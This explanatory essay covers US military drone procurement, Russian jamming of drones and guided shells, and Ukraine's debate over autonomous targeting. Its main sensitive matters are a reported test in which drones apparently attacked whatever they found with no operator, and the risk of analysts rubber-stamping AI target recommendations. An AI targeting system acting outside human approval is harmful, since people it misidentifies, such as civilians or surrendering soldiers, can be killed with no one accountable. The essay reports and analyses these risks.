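A small command post can still be easy to detect. The Spokesman-Review described one at Fort Irwin that consisted of little more than a folding table and four Humvees under camouflage netting, but its bright white Starlink terminal stood outside because the netting blocked the signal. At a training center in Louisiana, the opposing side identified a headquarters by its network name, "command post."

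The thread also mentioned "105 drone swarms," which more likely means one swarm of 105 drones. Even if they were small, 105 swarms would add up to hundreds of aircraft, but Defense News counted just over 240 pieces of technology of all kinds in the March experiment.

### Buying drones that soon go out of date

George's remark that the Army could not buy a drone and keep it for 20 years appeared in the tank article, three weeks after the exercise at Fort Irwin. Detsch used it to support his point that American leaders were having second thoughts about big, expensive drones and expected the future to be "cheap and attritable," meaning that an army can accept losing the drones in large numbers. The Army had already decided to give up two surveillance drones, the Shadow and the Raven, because it thought they could not survive in a modern war.

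The Pentagon's buying system is better suited to equipment that lasts than to drones. Congress funds particular programs, and the services often need permission to move the money elsewhere. That works tolerably for tanks, but an enemy may find a countermeasure to a drone before the Army gets permission to buy something else. George told Defense News that he wanted broader funding lines so that the Army could buy small amounts of whatever was working for soldiers and then switch. Congress would have less say in advance over what it was paying for, although George said the Army wanted oversight and would report its choices to Congress.

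Small batches also give manufacturers little reason to build large factories. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025, tries to get both flexibility and volume. It holds a series of contests, called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly competing one-way attack drones, and then places large orders with the best performers. The program aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Holding a new contest roughly every six months lets the Pentagon change models without starting again, which is close to what George had asked for.

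The 11 winners of the first Gauntlet were supposed to deliver all 22,320 drones on order within four and a half months. In *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) found from the program's own tracker that after more than five months they had delivered 13,440, and only three companies had finished. Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. Roblin thought the most likely cause of the delay was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that met American rules against Chinese components.

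The drones seem to be improving. In the second Gauntlet, held in Colorado in the summer of 2026, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers. In the first, only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometers, which Bendett had told Detsch two years before was the normal range for Ukraine's drones. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the second contest had a separate category for close-quarters fighting and only some of the models flew the long course. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

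Even if every order arrives, the United States will remain far behind Ukraine. Travis Metz, who runs the program, acknowledged this in a July 2026 interview for Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). He expected the $1.1 billion program to have ordered just under 200,000 drones in total by February 2027. He put Ukraine's output at about 500,000 FPV drones a month. At that rate, Ukrainian factories make as many drones as the program's expected total in 12 days, and as many as the first Gauntlet's winners had delivered by late August in less than a day.

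Metz argued that going from zero to 200,000 drones is much harder than growing from there, which is plausible, since the first orders have to pay for new factories and suppliers. But the early deliveries probably overstate what American industry can make by itself. Metz said the "vast majority" of drones in the first phase probably had Chinese motors, according to Skuratov's *Пентагон визнав* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary of the interview. The Pentagon barred Chinese motors and batteries for the second Gauntlet, and in July it made a fully domestic supply chain its final goal. Those rules make the supply safer in a war with China but will slow production in the meantime.

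The Pentagon is also bringing in Ukrainian companies. It invited six to the second Gauntlet, and all six had formed joint ventures with American manufacturers or were moving toward them, which is a condition for future orders. One of them, F-Drones, works with an Ohio company that was among the three companies to complete their first deliveries.

Outside the program, the United States sent its first squadron of one-way attack drones to the Middle East in December 2025, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). American forces in the region received more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems during 2026, at a cost of about $782 million, according to a Pentagon announcement in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 of these were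 for defense against drones, and just over 1,300 were attack drones.

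## Jamming, autonomy and human control

Detsch discussed jamming in both of his April 2024 pieces. In the tank article, he described Russia's "boxes of signals equipment strapped to tanks" and contrasted drones with artillery, which he called "immune to electronic warfare." In the feature, as excerpted on Slashdot, he reported that Army officials at Fort Irwin "jammed themselves, and a swarm of drones dropped out of the sky." The tank article doesn't discuss whether software should do the pilot's job when a jammer cuts off the pilot, a question many Ukrainian officers and engineers were already asking.

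### How a jammer beats a pilot

An FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera's picture back. The pilot can't steer if a jammer drowns out the first, and can't see where the drone is going if it drowns out the second. Jammed drones crash, land on the spot or, at best, return to base, according to The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*.

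A small jammer on a tank can be enough to cut a pilot's link to an attacking drone because the jammer is much closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 5 kilometers from the drone and the tank is 50 meters from it, a jammer with the same power as the pilot's transmitter reaches the drone 10,000 times as strongly. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control in the last seconds of an attack, when steering matters most.

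Russia also jams whole stretches of the front. The Kyiv Independent cited a RUSI finding that Russia had placed one large electronic warfare system about every 10 kilometers. One type, the Shipovnik-Aero, can locate a drone's operator to within a meter and pass the position to artillery, so the radio link endangers the pilot as well as the drone. Anatoliy Khrapchynsky, an executive at a Ukrainian company that makes anti-drone rifles, thought Russian electronic warfare was overrated and its only advantage was quantity, but quantity matters a lot on a front that hardly moves.

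### Which shells are immune

Detsch's remark about artillery is true of ordinary shells, which have no receiver to jam, but not of every 155 mm shell. The American Excalibur round steers by GPS. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than half of the Excalibur rounds hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than 10 percent did. The Ukrainian analysts blamed GPS jamming. They cautioned that crews had fired far fewer rounds in the later period and that observers had not seen many of them land, so the exact rate is uncertain.

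Ukraine gave up on Excalibur that year, and Washington stopped sending it. The shells Ukraine was pleading for in April 2024 were presumably nearly all unguided, so Detsch's sentence fitted the shortage he was writing about.

How well other guided weapons withstood jamming depended on how they navigated. Satellite-guided JDAM bombs began to miss within weeks of their arrival, some by three-quarters of a mile, and the manufacturer's improvements only partly restored their accuracy. Britain's Storm Shadow missile proved harder to jam because it also compares the ground below with a stored map. Autonomous drones likewise navigate with what they have on board, so they need no outside signal that the enemy could jam.

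Russian jamming brings down reconnaissance drones as well as attack drones. Unguided artillery shells can't be jammed, but somebody must find their targets, so the loss of reconnaissance drones can leave a gun crew with nothing to fire at.

### The swarm that fell at Fort Irwin

Alex Miller, General George's technology chief, confirmed the self-jamming in Defense News' *The robots are coming* (2024). He said the Army had fixed it by turning on a feature that manages how Wi-Fi traffic is routed. The exercise used many transmitters in the desert, including a decoy that imitated radio traffic to confuse the enemy. Miller said the exercise showed how complicated things would become once armies "clutter the environment intentionally."

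The swarm came down without enemy action, which is a warning to any army that plans to fly hundreds of drones next to its own jammers. But the Army responded by repairing the link rather than having the drones fly without one.

A US Army photo caption from March 11, 2024, copied to a forum run by the retailer RobotShop, describes soldiers at Fort Irwin entering the command for a ground robot to fire, so software did not control all the shooting.

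### Three ways around a jammer

Pilots can switch to a frequency that the jammer does not cover. Alex, the call sign of a trainer in a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, told Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, that he collects reports on Russian jammers, looks for gaps in their coverage and tells pilots which frequencies still work. But he said many Russian systems could now cover almost all frequencies, so gaps are getting harder to find.

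Some drones receive commands and send back video through a trailing fiber-optic cable instead of by radio. They cannot be jammed, although the cable occasionally breaks before the attack, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*. Cable also became much more expensive in 2026. Still, it weakens the claim that jamming makes autonomy inevitable, because an army that wanted only to beat jamming could buy cable and leave every decision with a person until impact.

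With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone by radio until the target comes into view and then marks it. Onboard software tracks the target through the camera and steers toward it, even if a jammer cuts the drone's links. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reported in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that the distance at which the software can lock on had grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and to 2 kilometers in the best conditions.

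A person still chooses the target and so remains in the loop. But once the link is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack if, for example, a civilian car pulls up beside the target. For that last kilometer, the drone is a little like the shell in Detsch's article, which nobody can jam or recall.

### How much the software helps

According to a CSIS study, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, so units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since one success takes about seven launches on average at a 15 percent success rate and between one and two at 75 percent. CSIS also says strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only if the starting rate is close to 20 percent.

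Bondar's starting rate of 10 to 20 percent is doubtful. Jajcay's team succeeded in 43 percent of its sorties with ordinary FPV drones, and an increase from 43 to 75 percent is less than a doubling. Bondar's rate may describe new pilots or heavily jammed sectors, where software would help most. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the manufacturers have an interest in making the gap look wide. She also noted that precision was not very high, because Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point. That may be enough against a truck, but it is less useful against a tank.

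Few drones had such software at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. The share has probably grown. In August 2026, Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* that drones flying without a constant live link had become fairly common in Ukraine, though he gave no number.

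### Too few soldiers

Ukraine also wants autonomy because it is short of people. Its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed when he took office that 200,000 soldiers had left their units without permission and that two million men of military age were evading mobilization. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* put frontline units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength, and some at 30 percent.

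Drone pilots are especially hard to replace. Alex told Gosselin-Malo that a beginner needs at least three months of training and some engineering skill, because pilots at the front have to repair their own drones. Russia also hunts them, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. Fiber-optic drones don't solve the problem because each one still needs a pilot.

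Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield." His near-term goal is for operators to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate goal is full autonomy. These steps are very different, because remote control can save pilots' lives without taking any decision away from them.

Ukraine has already made extensive use of remote control. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, it attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. In late 2025, its ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days, with soldiers reloading them every 48 hours. People steered the machines from a distance in both operations, although such operations can sound like autonomous warfare.

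Remote control can't reduce the number of operators much. At Fort Irwin, the US Army needed six soldiers for three armed robots. To save manpower, one person has to direct several machines at once, and that person can't watch each of them closely. This is developers' strongest argument for autonomy, and it applies even without jamming.

### Why Ukrainians keep a person deciding

Many Ukrainian officers want more autonomy but don't trust software with the decision to kill. Bondar explained why in an interview with Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody was killed, but the mistake persuaded the people involved that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. Every branch of the military Bondar spoke to told her that a human had to stay in the loop.

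She described this as a safety measure more than an ethical one. She said Ukraine does not put ethical questions first, because it needs "something very efficient that can kill Russians." That makes the commitment to human control weaker than it sounds. If the objection is that the software makes too many mistakes, it will fade as the software improves, but someone who thinks a machine should never choose to kill a person would object even to perfect software.

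The mistakes may be hard to fix, however. A drone that explodes on its only flight has to carry a cheap chip, which can run only a small model. CSIS said recognition software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but also that it struggles to track camouflaged and fast-moving targets. Telling one side's infantry from the other's is presumably harder than spotting a tank, especially when soldiers on both sides are muddy and some use captured equipment.

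Bondar and Mako disagree about Ukraine's rules on military AI. Bondar told Nover that Ukraine had no law or regulation limiting it, only a white paper without legal force. Mako wrote more than a year later that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, that would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine openly buys. An earlier Small Wars Journal item, from June 2026, more plausibly describes the rules as barring *fully autonomous* targeting at that stage. Ukraine may have adopted such a rule after Bondar spoke, or Mako and the June item may both be describing a military policy that is not law.

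### The "Terminator mode" test

Mako's August 2026 article drew attention to a claim that Ukrainian drones had already killed people with no human in control. The claim comes from New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on June 10, in which a senior figure in Ukraine's defense industry described a test from two years earlier.

That figure was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. He said a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters toward a section of the front 3 to 5 kilometers away. On arrival, they began searching for targets and attacked whatever they found. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The unit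 then sent piloted drones to inspect the area, and they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck."

The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, as he acknowledged in Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. Nobody watched the strikes, so the only evidence is what the piloted drones showed afterward, and many other weapons in that sector could have killed the two soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy. The date is also uncertain. Mako put the test around mid-2024, but Kokhanovskyy placed it during counteroffensive operations, which would better fit the summer of 2023.

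Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thought it was unlikely to do so. Its official position is that it fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. That could be true even if the test took place, because Kokhanovskyy said that nobody had used the method more widely. A single trial is also consistent with Bondar's conclusion that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in service.

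Something like it probably did happen, since the technology was simple enough. The drones did not have to tell a Russian from a Ukrainian if commanders had decided that everyone in the area was an enemy. That assumption also makes the method so dangerous, because a medic, a soldier trying to surrender and a civilian who had stayed behind would all have counted as targets. The commander chose the area, as with an artillery barrage or a minefield, but nobody authorized or supervised individual strikes, so the human was out of the loop.

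Mako worries about legal accountability after such an attack. The law of war requires someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive, and it holds commanders responsible for the weapons they use. If a drone leaves no video and no operator's log, investigators have little evidence, and an army can easily deny a violation. In this case, even the developer could not say exactly what his drones had hit.

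If the test took place in mid-2024, it came within months of Detsch's tank article and went unreported for two years, which supports Bendett's warning about how little outsiders see.

### When approval becomes a formality

The Cipher Brief argues that people can stay in the loop and still have little control when they use Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week. People still validate the targets and decide what to fire at them, but tired analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they have no time to check.

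The weekly total alone doesn't prove that analysts rubber-stamp the software's recommendations, since 25 analysts working 40 hours each could give every one of the 12,000 targets five minutes. Rubber-stamping is more likely during a large attack, when hundreds of targets appear in an hour and a delay lets them escape. The article gives no figures for how often Ukrainian analysts reject a recommendation, so the risk is plausible but unproven. It sensibly proposes auditing how often people overrule the software and treating approval rates near 100 percent as a warning.

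The same article makes the opposite case for air defense. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could let through drones that kill people, while a mistaken interception will usually destroy only a drone. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already allows for weapons like this. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a looser standard than human approval of every strike, and it permits supervised systems to defend bases against saturation attacks.

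The case for letting software fire is much stronger for interceptors than for drones that hunt infantry. Small Wars Journal reports that Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that requires a human only at the last step. That gives humans more control than Octopus does, and far more than they had in the 2024 test he described.

Mako wanted Washington to spell out when commanders may take people out of the loop and to push for international standards on testing and accountability. He thought rivals would ignore a total ban. He feared that once one side uses swarms that need no human approval, the others will automate their defenses to keep up, and a mistake could escalate before anyone has time to intervene. Nothing of that kind has happened in Ukraine, where both sides have fought at full intensity for years and there is little room to escalate at the front. The argument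 applies better to a crisis between countries that are still at peace.

### Autonomy and the stalemate

Wilde (2024) warned in *Technology alone won’t break the stalemate in Ukraine* that autonomy could work as its developers hope and still not win the war. He granted that neither side had many other options, since both presidents seemed reluctant to order new mobilizations. But he found the focus on drones and AI puzzling, because a technology-centered strategy seemed to have helped turn Russia's planned three-day war into a two-year war of attrition. The Spectator's *The drone delusion* (2026) repeated the warning after drones had become the main cause of death on both sides. It said that believing a single technology can bring a cheap, quick victory is a "catastrophic mistake."

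Ukraine's gains in 2026 are some evidence against Wilde's pessimism about drones. They are much weaker evidence about autonomy, because Ukraine had also acquired far more drones with far longer ranges, and nobody has separated the effect of the software from the effect of those changes.

The history of jamming partly supports his caution. Excalibur worked well for about a year before Russia learned to jam it, and a Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that he expected Russia to be able to jam the weapons that still worked within another year. Software that needs no radio link is safe from jamming, but it still has to recognize its targets, and Russia can change how its vehicles and soldiers look. CSIS found that developers have to keep training their models on new battlefield data for this reason. Russia can copy a drone's frame in weeks, but encryption makes the software harder to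 copy, so Ukraine may keep each software advantage for longer than it kept Excalibur's.
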